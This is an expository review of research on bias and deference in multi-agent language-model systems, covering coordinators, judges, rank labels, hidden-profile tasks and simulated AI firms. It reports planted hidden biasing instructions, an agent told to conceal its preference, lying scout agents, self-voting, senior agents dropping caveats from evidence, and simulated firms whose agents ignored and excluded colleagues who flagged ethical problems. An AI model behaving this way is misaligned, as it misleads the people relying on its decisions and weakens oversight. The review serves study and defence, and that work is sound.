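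The experiment used three systems. The first has a single agent, the predictor, which estimates each student's chance of failing. The second adds an explainer, which reads statistics about past students and writes guidance for the predictor. The third also has a judge and a conventional statistical model trained on past results. If the predictor and the statistical model agree on whether a student will pass, the system uses the statistical model's estimate. If they disagree, the judge decides after reading both estimates, the student's record and the explainer's guidance.

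The explainer and the judge each do part of a coordinator's job, although no agent in these systems divides a task among workers. The explainer's guidance works much like a brief, and the judge chooses between conflicting results.

The bias score measures how far the hidden instruction moved the predictions. If b is the share of a group that the system expects to fail without the instruction, and r is the share with it, then

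bias score = (b − r for the favoured group) + (r − b for the other group).

Suppose the system normally expects 30% of each sex to fail, and the instruction changes this to 15% of female and 35% of male students. The score is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A score of zero means the instruction had no effect, but the system may still be unfair, because any disparity in the normal run cancels out.

Wu and colleagues ran each system on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus, with the same model in every role. These are the scores for mathematics students when the instruction favoured female students.

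| System | Biased agent | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | Predictor | 0.088 | 0.387 | 0.246 |
| With explainer | Explainer | 0.066 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| With explainer | Predictor | 0.165 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| With explainer | Both | 0.132 | 0.497 | 0.225 |
| With statistical model and judge | Explainer | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| With statistical model and judge | Predictor | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
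| With statistical model and judge | Judge | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| With statistical model and judge | All three | 0.103 | 0.366 | 0.157 |

In the two-agent system, a biased predictor did more than twice as much harm on average as a biased explainer. The explainer saw only statistics about the whole group and had to hide its preference, so it could probably pass on only a general leaning. The predictor could apply the biased instruction to each student. In the largest system, the averages for the three positions are too close to rank in a test of only about 79 students.

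With Gemini 3, biasing all three agents gave a score of 0.366, almost twice the sum of the three separate effects (0.188). Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction amplifies bias beyond that sum. Their other results don't support a general rule, because the combined score was slightly above the sum for GPT-5.4 (0.103 against 0.070) and below it for the other three models.

The experiment didn't test why GPT-5.4 barely moved while Gemini 3 moved most. The models may differ in how they resolve conflicting instructions. The agents' ordinary prompts ask for fairness, and the judge's says that sex must not disproportionately influence its decision. A model that puts these instructions above the hidden one would hardly move. Repeating the runs without the fairness wording would be an easy way to test this. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus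 predicted least accurately and still moved less than Gemini 3 in most of these tests.

The direction of the bias mattered too. As a single predictor, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.296 when the instruction favoured female mathematics students and 0.043 when it favoured male ones. Among students of Portuguese, the instruction had a stronger effect on all five models when it favoured male students. A developer who tested one direction on one set of students could wrongly conclude that a model resists this kind of instruction.

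### What the statistical model and the judge stopped

Adding the statistical model and the judge cut the average effect of a biased predictor by 74%, from 0.205 to 0.054. The statistical model doesn't read prompts, so a prompt can't make it favour a group. The biased predictor also can't decide any case alone, because the system uses the statistical model's estimate when the two agree, and an unbiased judge reviews the student's record when they disagree.

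The protection was much weaker when the judge was biased as well. With every language-model agent biased, the average score was 0.157, only 30% below the 0.225 of the two-agent system. With Gemini 3, for example, biasing only the judge gave a score of 0.008, because the judge decided few cases. Biasing the explainer and predictor gave 0.141, and biasing the judge as well raised this to 0.366. The biased predictions differed from the statistical model's more often, so more students went to a judge with the same bias.

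A coordinator that runs on the same model as its workers could fail like this if they share a bias. It would handle routine cases well, but its bias would matter most in disputed cases, where the user relies on its judgement.

The statistical model learns from past results, so it can reproduce a disparity already in them, and the bias score would not detect this. It also needs records with known outcomes. A lender or a school has these, but the bicycle retailer has no table of past market reports marked right or wrong. The retailer could use a conventional sales forecast to check the report's growth figure, but not its choice of topics.

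### How a first answer hardens

A system can become more biased even if nobody plants a bias in it. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* starts from whatever slight preference the first agent expresses and follows it through the system. Its 70 scenarios include decisions about a kidney transplant, a work visa and a job offer. Each scenario presents three candidates in nearly identical circumstances who differ in age, gender and race. Each agent assigns the candidates probabilities that add up to 100% and gives a reason.

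The researchers treat an even split as unbiased and measure departures from it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With three candidates, their calculation reduces to

G = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability).

A split of 60%, 20% and 20% gives 0.267, and a split of 70%, 20% and 10% gives 0.400.

In the simplest layout, four identical agents answer in turn, and each reads the reasoning of all those before it. The preference grew from the first agent to the fourth with seven of the eight models. The average gap between the most and least favoured candidates widened from 12 to 16 percentage points with GPT-4o, and from 40 to 58 with DeepSeek-R1. Only with Gemini 1.5 Pro did it narrow, from 22 to 18. The preference grew less when each agent read only the previous agent's reasoning.

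Giving the agents different professions (such as doctor and lawyer) or different functions did not stop the growth. With DeepSeek-V3, an agent assigned to re-examine the earlier reasoning reduced the gap from 22 points to 14, but the summariser after it brought the gap back to 22. A reviewer in the middle of a chain therefore achieves little if the last agent can return to the earlier view.

Three more elaborate layouts begin with one agent and end with a summariser. The parallel layout most resembles a coordinator with workers. In it, the first agent gives its reasoning to four others, which each assess the case, and the summariser combines everything. The preference grew from first agent to summariser with all eight models. It roughly doubled with GPT-4o, from 11 points to 22, but barely grew with DeepSeek-R1.

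A single added sentence can start this process. In one example, three equally qualified people aged 40, 60 and 90 apply for a work visa. A Gemini model split its probability 40%, 30% and 30%, and its response included the point that the law forbids discrimination. The researchers then added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." The first agent in a chain now gave the youngest applicant 60% and the oldest 10%. The second raised the youngest to 70%, and the third and fourth repeated the second agent's figures.

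The first agent therefore did most of the damage, and the later agents preserved it. A coordinator could do the same by including a sentence in a brief that is true in general but irrelevant to the case. If the retailer's coordinator mentioned that young people adopt new technology early, four workers might all study young buyers. However, the evidence comes from a single scenario in which the agents were instructed to consider age, race and gender, and the first agent explained that it was following that instruction.

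The test of mixed models used only one pair, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In a fully connected system, the preference grew to 2.04 times its starting level with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both. Mixing therefore reduced the growth compared with GPT-4o-mini alone but did not prevent it. The ratios don't show the starting levels, and the preference grew least with DeepSeek-R1 partly because that model already had by far the strongest preferences of the eight models.

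A lopsided split in any of these results is not necessarily unfair. Preferring a patient of 50 to one of 90 for a scarce kidney may reflect how many years each would benefit, and one scenario credits a job candidate with an implausible 100 years of experience. The experiments show that agents become more decided as they read each other. Later agents would strengthen the first preference whether it was reasonable or prejudiced.

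### Cooperation, debate and competition

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* uses questions with a known unbiased answer. Each question mentions two social groups and offers a stereotyped answer about each, but the correct choice is always that there isn't enough information to answer. Four agents answer separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. The researchers told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete, and in some runs had each agent represent a social group.

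Agents did by far the worst when they competed. With GPT-4.1-mini on one benchmark, and agents representing the groups in question, all four gave stereotype-free final answers in 84% of conversations when they cooperated, 78% when they debated and 27% when they competed. When competing agents represented no group, the figure was 87%, so most of the harm came from combining competition with group representation.

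Even cooperating teams did slightly worse than a single agent, which gave a stereotype-free answer 86% of the time, but this comparison can't show whether talking made the average agent more biased. The test is stricter for a team, because one stereotyped answer among four counts as a failure. Four independent agents that each succeed 86% of the time would all succeed only about 56% of the time, though the agents' errors are probably correlated, which would raise that figure.

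The measures of growth track the agents themselves. New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first exchange, and later rounds seldom removed them. Amplification, the number of stereotyped answers in each round divided by the number at the start, more than doubled for the GPT model under cooperation and debate but fell slightly under competition. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with amplification more than tripling under competition.

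A cooperative team can therefore have few biased conversations and still spread a stereotype efficiently once one appears. In a hierarchy, the first exchange is usually the coordinator's brief, so these results give a reason to check the brief before the workers begin. Applying the results to a hierarchy is an inference, since the agents in this experiment were peers.

### A simple model of influence

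Averaging gives a way to estimate how much a coordinator's position adds to its influence. Suppose each agent holds an opinion that a number can express, such as expected growth in demand. In every round, each worker moves a fraction a of the way towards the coordinator's opinion, and the coordinator moves a fraction b of the way towards the workers' average. If c is the coordinator's opinion and w the workers' average, the next round's opinions are

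new c = (1 − b) × c + b × w

new w = (1 − a) × w + a × c.

The sum a × c + b × w is the same after each round as before it. Once everyone agrees, the final opinion must therefore be

a/(a + b) × the coordinator's first opinion + b/(a + b) × the workers' first average.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, prove an equivalent result. The coordinator's share is a/(a + b). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the coordinator has a 75% share, whereas each of five equal peers would have 20%.

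Suppose the coordinator of the cargo-bike report expects demand to grow by 20% a year, and its four workers' findings average 4%. After one round, the coordinator's estimate is 16.8% and the workers' average is 13.6%. After two rounds, the figures are 16.2% and 15.5%, and both eventually settle at 16%. Five equal peers with the same starting estimates would settle at 7.2%.

The number of workers does not appear in the formula, so adding workers doesn't dilute the coordinator's bias if a and b stay the same. With a hundred workers, its share would still be 75%. An equal peer in a group of five would have a 20% share. For the coordinator's share to be that low, it would need to give the workers' average four times the weight that they give its opinion. If it gives their average no weight, b is zero and its share is 100%.

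A second version of the model uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups and in which every honest agent always keeps some attachment to its first opinion. Abedini and colleagues use it to compare how much influence an agent that never changes its opinion has in different positions. If there are five agents and the honest ones draw half of their final opinion from others, their formulas show that the stubborn agent's opinion makes up 60% of the group's average when it is the coordinator, 36% when it is one of five peers and 28% when it is a worker under an honest coordinator. If members weigh each other equally, the stubborn coordinator's share approaches 50% as the group grows, while a single stubborn peer's or worker's share approaches zero.

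### Where language models depart from averaging

An average can't be more extreme than the opinions that go into it, but the chains in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* often ended with stronger preferences than the averaging model would predict from similar agents with similar first answers. Agents evidently treat a reason they read for a preference as new evidence, even if it came from a copy of themselves that had read the same case.

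In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 discuss AI regulation, vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Between zero and ten agents stayed at +2 throughout, while the rest began between −1 and +1 and could move by one step per round. Each agent read every other agent's opinion and reasons.

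On AI regulation, a small minority of fixed agents had a large effect. The other agents moved by 0.25 on average with two fixed agents in the group and by 1.49 with ten, mostly within the first three rounds. But on the other three topics, they moved by 0.66 to 0.78 with no fixed agents. If they had only averaged their opinions, they would have ended near zero. The model apparently leans towards vaccine mandates, stricter immigration policy and climate action, and discussion brings this out. On climate change, the shift was smaller with two fixed agents (0.61) than with none (0.77).

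If all the agents run on one model, they may drift in a direction that none of them argued for at the start. Researchers could blame the coordinator for this drift, but replacing only the coordinator would leave most of it in place.

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that a stubborn minority sways language models more than the classical Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts. With ten fixed agents, opinion in their version of that model shifted by only 0.47. However, they had set its neutral agents to keep half their weight on their initial opinions permanently, which limits the shift. Under plain averaging, in which each neutral agent adopts the mean of the other 49 every round, ten fixed agents would move the rest by about 1.80. Llama's shift on AI regulation falls between these two figures, so whether it is surprisingly large depends on which model it is compared with.

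The agents' wording also came to resemble the fixed minority's, even where their opinions had moved only moderately. A coordinator that reads similar reports from its workers could then overestimate how much they agree. The evidence for this is weaker, since text similarity and opinions are measured on different scales, and agents on the same side of an issue naturally use similar words.

Abedini and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain averaging fitted language models poorly, and they report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted well in their own tests. The 75% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how position creates influence. To predict how a real system would behave, a developer would have to estimate a and b for its models and prompts, and allow for any drift the models share.

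### Planting the bias in the coordinator

Few experiments bias a coordinator specifically. The most direct is in *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026). In its star layout, a central agent makes a first decision and sends it to four outer agents, which decide in turn and report back. The central agent then makes the final decision. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, will reoffend or will return to hospital.

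The researchers replaced one agent's answer with a fixed one that was always "true" for men and "false" for women and gave an openly sexist reason. For income, the reason given for a woman was that women are well known not to earn that much. Replacing the answer gives more control than a biased prompt because the researchers know exactly what the other agents read.

With Qwen3-8B, planting an answer in the central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Planting the same answer in one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the final decisions. Planting it in all four changed about 13.5%, still fewer than planting it in the central agent alone. The planted answer must have matched many of the decisions the outer agents would normally have made, so 27% understates how often they adopted it when they would otherwise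 have disagreed.

The results for outer agents don't fit averaging either. Under averaging, three biased workers should have about three-quarters of the effect of four. Instead, the central agent seems to have kept its initial position until every worker contradicted it.

In the star, biasing the central agent had the largest effect for every model, but the models reacted differently. In chains, Qwen3-8B moved towards the planted stereotype, while Gemma 4 26B moved away from it, which can't happen if agents average each other's views with positive weights. Gemma 4 12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in a chain, but in no consistent direction, so the gap between men and women hardly changed. An audit that measured only that gap would have missed these changes. When Chataigner and colleagues planted random answers in Qwen3-8B systems instead, many decisions changed but did not lean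 the same way, so the content of the bias mattered.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a study of agents trying to agree on a shared name, also suggests that an agent's position affects its influence. It reports that the most efficient way to overturn a group's convention was to place agents that never change their choice at the group's best-connected points.

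A central agent can also moderate a discussion. In *MAEBE* (2025), a supervisor guided six agents running on different models towards one answer to moral questions. These agents changed their answers under peer pressure less often than similar agents that spoke in turn, because the supervisor tried to balance their views. A central position magnifies the effect of whatever the coordinator does, including treating views fairly.

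The experiments disagree about which layout is safest. In *Corrupting Ties*, chains were the most vulnerable and densely connected peers were among the least. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, a chain of five GPT-4o-mini agents kept 87% of conversations free of stereotypes, a star 86% and a fully connected group 82%. The source of the bias may explain the disagreement. Unbiased peers can outvote a single agent with a planted bias, but when any agent may produce a stereotype, more connections give it more ways to spread. A coordinator is therefore most dangerous when its own bias is the main concern, and may be useful when the main concern is bias in the workers.

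Much of what these experiments suggest about coordinators is still inference. The evidence that a first answer becomes entrenched comes from chains and related layouts, and the evidence on stubborn minorities comes from groups of peers. Even in the star layout, the central agent doesn't divide the task or write briefs for the others. All five agents run on the same small model, and each reads the whole case.

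Real workers might be easier to mislead, because they often have only the information in the brief. A biased coordinator would also apply its slant again when it combined the results, whereas Chataigner and colleagues replaced only the central agent's first answer and let that agent make the final decision normally. But workers that run on a stronger model might not adopt the slant. Qwen3-8B changed less when the researchers turned on its explicit reasoning.

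### Reducing the coordinator's influence

In the averaging model, lowering a, the weight workers put on the coordinator's opinion, reduces the coordinator's share. If a falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and b stays at 0.2, that share falls from 75% to 50%. One way to lower a is to have workers record their own answers before they read the coordinator's. Chataigner and colleagues found some support for this among peer agents, which were less likely to stick with a planted answer if they had already given a genuine one.

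A check has to be independent of the slant, however, and asking more workers doesn't guarantee that. In the security tests by Mao and colleagues, one of four workers was harmful. Making the coordinator consult all four raised the share of tasks in which evidence contradicted the risky answer from 16% to 35%, but it also raised the share in which evidence supported that answer from 39% to 65%. An independent check was more clearly useful, and cut the coordinator's adoption of unsafe advice from 64% to 35%.

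*The Social Cost of Intelligence* planted a biased instruction in randomly chosen agents and tested several defences, including telling agents to distrust suspicious messages and giving them a false memory of having refused one. Adding agents that represented no social group worked best, but Llama 3.1 8B remained highly vulnerable under every defence. None of these tests planted the instruction in a coordinator, and the averaging model gives a reason to doubt that adding workers would help much in that case.

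Reading the agents' reasons is also an unreliable check. In the income task, Chataigner and colleagues examined decisions that had been right until the planted answer changed them. The agents began dismissing a woman's education and capital gains as insufficient and accepting weaker evidence for a man. Some explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decision. A developer would do better to submit the same profile twice, changing only the gender, and compare the decisions.

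## Rank experiments: whether agents correct a senior agent or defer to it

A slanted brief does less harm if a worker detects the mistake and reports it, and the coordinator accepts the correction. Suppose a coordinator misframes 10% of tasks, a worker detects half of these mistakes and reports 40% of those it detects, and the coordinator accepts a quarter of the reports. The team then repairs 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of the mistakes, so the share of misframed tasks falls only from 10% to 9.5%. If the worker reported 90% of the mistakes it detected, the share would still be 8.9%. If the coordinator also accepted 90% of the reports, it would be 6.0%.

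These rates are invented, but experiments on rank give some idea of how often junior agents yield and how often senior ones do.

### Seniority in a film-review task

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts a 1972 experiment on Air Force personnel. The airmen judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, learned their partner's choice and then chose again. They deferred more often to a partner they believed was an officer, although rank has no bearing on how well someone judges such patterns.

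In Barkett's version, two models rate how positive the same film review is, from 0 to 1. Each model then receives information about the other, along with both ratings, and rates the review again. A model counts as deferring if its second rating moves more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Each condition covers about 500 reviews, and both models are small and old.

| Pair | Labels | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | Partner deferred |
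|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano with a copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with a copy of itself | Nano senior, copy junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nano senior, Turbo junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nano junior, Turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

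In a pilot, Barkett gave the models only credentials, such as degrees and years of experience. The gap in deference was 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). In the main experiment, he called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and told them whose judgement took precedence. The gap between two copies of the same model grew to 35 points.

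Barkett concludes that models respond to instructions about authority and largely ignore social status. The claim about instructions fits the data well, but the claim about status goes too far, because credentials in the relevant field are a sign of skill. Neither version tested a status with no bearing on the task, like the airmen's rank.

In the mixed pair, calling the more capable model senior halved its deference, from 75.7% to 37.1%, and left the weaker model's unchanged. This result matters most for choosing a coordinator, because a developer who puts the strongest model in charge, and tells it so, may make it harder to correct. Barkett measured only movement in the ratings, though, so the experiment can't show whether they got better or worse when a model yielded.

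### Why the reversed labels failed

When Barkett made GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior model, both models deferred about three-quarters of the time, as they had without labels. He suggests that they have some implicit sense of which of them is more capable and disregard a label that contradicts it.

This is hard to believe, because the prompt templates don't name the partner's model and each pair meets only once, so a model has only one number from which to judge its partner's ability. GPT-4.1 nano also deferred far more to the weaker model than to a copy of itself, when it should have deferred less if it recognised the weakness.

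A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model. Barkett's rates cover all the reviews, including any that both models rated the same, where neither can move towards the other. Suppose a model defers in 80% of disagreements, regardless of which model it disagrees with. If it disagrees with a copy of itself on 60% of reviews and with another model on 90%, it will defer to the copy on 48% of reviews and to the other model on 72%, without judging the ability of either.

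On this account, both models already yielded in most disagreements, so a junior label could not make them yield much more. Only a senior label could make much difference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't respond to it. Perhaps it was worse at following that kind of instruction. Running two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same labels would help to settle this, because if the senior copy still yielded, a more capable partner could not be the reason.

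Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also found in *Belief in Authority* that authority works mainly by making the senior agent stubborn. They had an agent playing a member of the public discuss two pieces of writing with an agent in an authoritative role for 12 turns. The authority kept to its position while the other agent was flexible, but when the authority took no clear position, it did not have this influence. With GPT-4o on one of the two datasets, agreement rose by an average of about 8 points by the fourth turn when the authority was an expert, specialist or attorney, and by less than 2 when it was a judge, foreman or manager. A coordinator introduced as an expert may therefore be harder to contradict than one introduced as a manager.

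### A wrong senior and a faulty worker

Deference is most harmful when the correct answer is already available. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent used clinical guidelines to recommend the right plan. The third agent, a senior clinician prompted to distrust such guidelines, recommended a wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then completed the work.

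The final plan was right in all ten runs when the prompts for these last two agents didn't mention the clinician's standing. It was wrong in all ten when the prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, even though they also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken. The auditor was allowed to check only for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, so only the summariser was free to reject the plan on clinical grounds. This is a single scenario, but the change is far too large to be due to chance.

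*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority labels draw models towards the endorsed answer whether it is right or wrong, so a label helps if the senior agent is usually right. The paper recommends basing any extra weight given to an agent's answer on its record at the task.

The best-known evidence for hierarchy comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems and measured how much performance fell on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 9.2% and 12.1% for two ways of introducing errors, but still ranks them the most resilient. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the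 numbers are mainly of historical interest.

In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker, either a debater under a judge or a solver whose work a critic reviewed. The experiment shows that a sound senior agent can limit the effect of a faulty worker. The researchers think this is because the senior agent sees several versions of the same answer. The coordinator of the cargo-bike report can't compare prices in this way because only one worker looks them up.

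In a smaller test, Huang, Zhou and colleagues made the agents that hand out work faulty in one flat system and one linear one. On programming problems, the flat system scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. The linear system scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. They conclude that errors by higher-level agents do more harm. This is plausible, but with 164 problems, each gap is at most about one standard error. They also noticed that the assistant struggled to recognise bad instructions, because its role was to follow them.

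### Facts that only one agent holds

Sometimes no agent can detect a mistake alone, because the evidence is scattered. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* gives a good example. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ask four agents to choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

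- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the four facts looks decisive by itself, so an agent has little reason to mention any one of them.

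Anthropic ran a test of this kind in August 2026, alongside its game-building swarms. Groups of four agents discussed scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted between two options. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the reasoning was easy. The low scores are roughly what random voting would produce, since four random votes would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time (5 cases in 16).

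Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts, and larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once it was mentioned, but they didn't ask what the others might know. People have the same trouble. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

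Anthropic's test had no coordinator, so it can't show whether one would help. In principle, a coordinator is well placed to help because it can ask every worker what it found. But in their summaries, workers can easily omit a fact whose importance depends on what another worker found. Suppose the worker researching prices notices that a rival is selling off its cargo bikes at a discount, and the worker researching patents finds that the same rival has registered a new battery design. Each may leave out its finding as a detail, but together the two findings suggest that a new model is coming, which could change the retailer's plans.

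The wording of the coordinator's request therefore matters, because "Summarise your findings" encourages workers to repeat what supports the obvious conclusion. The coordinator would do better to ask for anything unexpected, including facts that seem unimportant. Li and colleagues improved results substantially with a structured communication method, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how agents exchange information and that a coordinator could impose a better method.

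### How senior agents treat the reports they receive

A senior agent can ignore a worker's report even when it contains a decisive fact. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in senior roles, using reports written in advance so that they could change one feature at a time.

In one task, agents decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Three reviews made generic points against the real conference's decision, and one made specific points in favour of it. An area chair read the paper and the reviews and made a recommendation, and a programme chair then decided. The decision followed the generic majority 48% of the time. When the models saw only the paper, they reached the decision the majority favoured 31% of the time, so the reviews accounted for about 17 percentage points. Removing the numerical scores from the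 reviews barely changed this, so the chairs were responding to the majority's arguments and not just to its scores.

Xie and colleagues then told the chairs their duties, including to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes. The rate fell to 28%, and on average the majority no longer influenced the chairs. But the chairs also became less likely to follow a specific majority that agreed with the real decision, doing so 91% of the time instead of 99%.

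General ability poorly predicted which models resisted the majority. Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the eight, followed it in 20% of cases, no more often than it would have from the paper alone. GLM-5.3 ranked third in capability and followed it in 71%, the highest rate.

A second senior agent added little protection. The programme chair had the paper and all the reviews, yet its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. With the explicit instruction to override vote counting, the programme chair still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases.

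Senior agents also dropped limitations from the evidence they reported. In another task, a committee chair wrote a report from witnesses' evidence, in which each key claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample. The chairs dropped both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited, and from 33% when they knew their duties. The human annotators disagreed widely about what counts as dropping a limitation, so the difference between the two figures is more trustworthy than either figure. For the retailer, "sales rose 30% in a survey of 40 shops" would become "sales rose 30%".

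Simulated judges handled errors much better when they could check them. When a lawyer's argument misstated a procedural fact and the correct record was available, only 2.9% of rulings adopted the error. But judges given no instructions about their duties openly corrected it only 9% of the time. A coordinator that silently drops a worker's error protects the report but gives the worker no chance to fix other work that depends on the error.

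### Peer voting as an alternative

If rank causes deference, a team could work without ranks. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers and voted on them. A new answer restarted the vote, and the model whose answer won wrote the final response after reading all the other answers.

The team averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, against 80.5% for GPT-5, the best single model. It was not significantly better than the best single model on any of the three. In practice, a team is useful because nobody has to know beforehand which model is best for a task, though running four models costs more than running one.

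Voting also discarded correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right on 95.5% of questions, but the team was right on only 87.4%. On a question about how many of six stars a telescope could observe, only Claude worked out that one star was bright enough to saturate the detector, and the other three models outvoted it.

By default, the agents didn't know who had written an answer or how others had voted. When Tian and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and won 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%, and every tie involved at least one agent voting for itself. When the researchers showed the running votes instead, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some agents gave an answer's existing majority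 as a reason to vote for it. Removing the coordinator doesn't remove undue influence, because whichever agent votes first can gain it. These figures don't show whether accuracy fell.

Every agent in this experiment saw the whole question, but in a hidden-profile task the information is divided among the members. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of AI-assisted human groups, explains that the members have to exchange and combine what they know, and that a simple majority vote or an average of their preferences is not enough.

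### Remedies for deference

Hiding identities is the easiest remedy. It reduced self-voting here, and hiding names was also the most consistent defence in the security tests by Mao and colleagues. It works best on the text given to the coordinator. A worker's brief will always be identifiable as the coordinator's, but the prompt can leave out praise for the coordinator's experience, and doing so was enough to prevent every error in the medical chain. Hiding names can remove useful information about reliability, so a developer could replace them with each worker's measured record on similar tasks.

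Private first answers prevent an early vote from swaying the other agents, but they don't stop agents from yielding later. Barkett's models all rated the review privately first, and the junior copy still moved towards its senior 59% of the time. The system has to keep the first answers and give them to whoever makes the final decision. Even then, they help only if each worker knows enough to answer. In the hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, so counting their private answers would have lowered accuracy. In such cases, the workers should privately record their facts before they learn which conclusion the coordinator favours.

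A duty to report dissent acts directly on the worker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested a similar measure by telling every agent that it could challenge the others' work. A faulty programmer had cut a three-agent programming team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and this instruction raised it to 70.7. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected all messages instead raised it to 74.4, and using both measures raised it to 75.0. However, the faulty agent was again a worker, and challenging a colleague's code may be easier than challenging a coordinator's brief.

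The opening arithmetic shows why requiring workers to object achieves little if the coordinator won't yield. The coordinator must also be required to weigh their objections, and the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that a few sentences in its prompt can make a real difference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a compulsory minority report but did not test one. If the report went to the user unedited, the retailer would learn that one of the four workers had disagreed, even if the coordinator had dismissed the objection.

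Paying more attention to lone dissenters also makes a coordinator easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. A coordinator should therefore check an objection before deciding whether to change the plan, for example by sending a second worker to the same source.

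## Simulated AI firms: what is lost when the task is divided

An objection can disappear without any coordinator having weighed it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built simulated firms out of language models and compared each firm with one model doing the same job. Some agents emailed their colleagues about ethical problems. The colleagues ignored the emails and left those agents out of later ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, the firms' work served the client better on average and treated other people worse. This bias is a slant towards the client's stated goal, and it appeared without being planted, unlike the social stereotypes in the planted-bias experiments.

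### A consultancy and a software team

The consultancy answers requests from clients. Managers, such as a research director, oversee the work. Specialists analyse costs and other matters, and interns do single tasks such as web searches. In each round, an agent can email the colleagues on its contact list. One specialist, the communications director, gathers the contributions and writes the proposal. The coordinator's job is therefore split between the managers, who assign the work, and the communications director, who combines it.

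The software team is closer to an ordinary hierarchy. A project manager reads the requirements, divides them into tickets and assigns the tickets to coders. The coders work on shared files, and each piece needs another coder's approval. This approval step is the only way the coders communicate with each other.

Ten of the 12 tasks are consulting requests based on cases that US federal agencies brought over conduct such as cheating on emissions tests and breaking export controls. The other two are software tasks. One involves a news recommender that should attract views without spreading misinformation, and the other involves a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Neither program can fully meet both of its goals.

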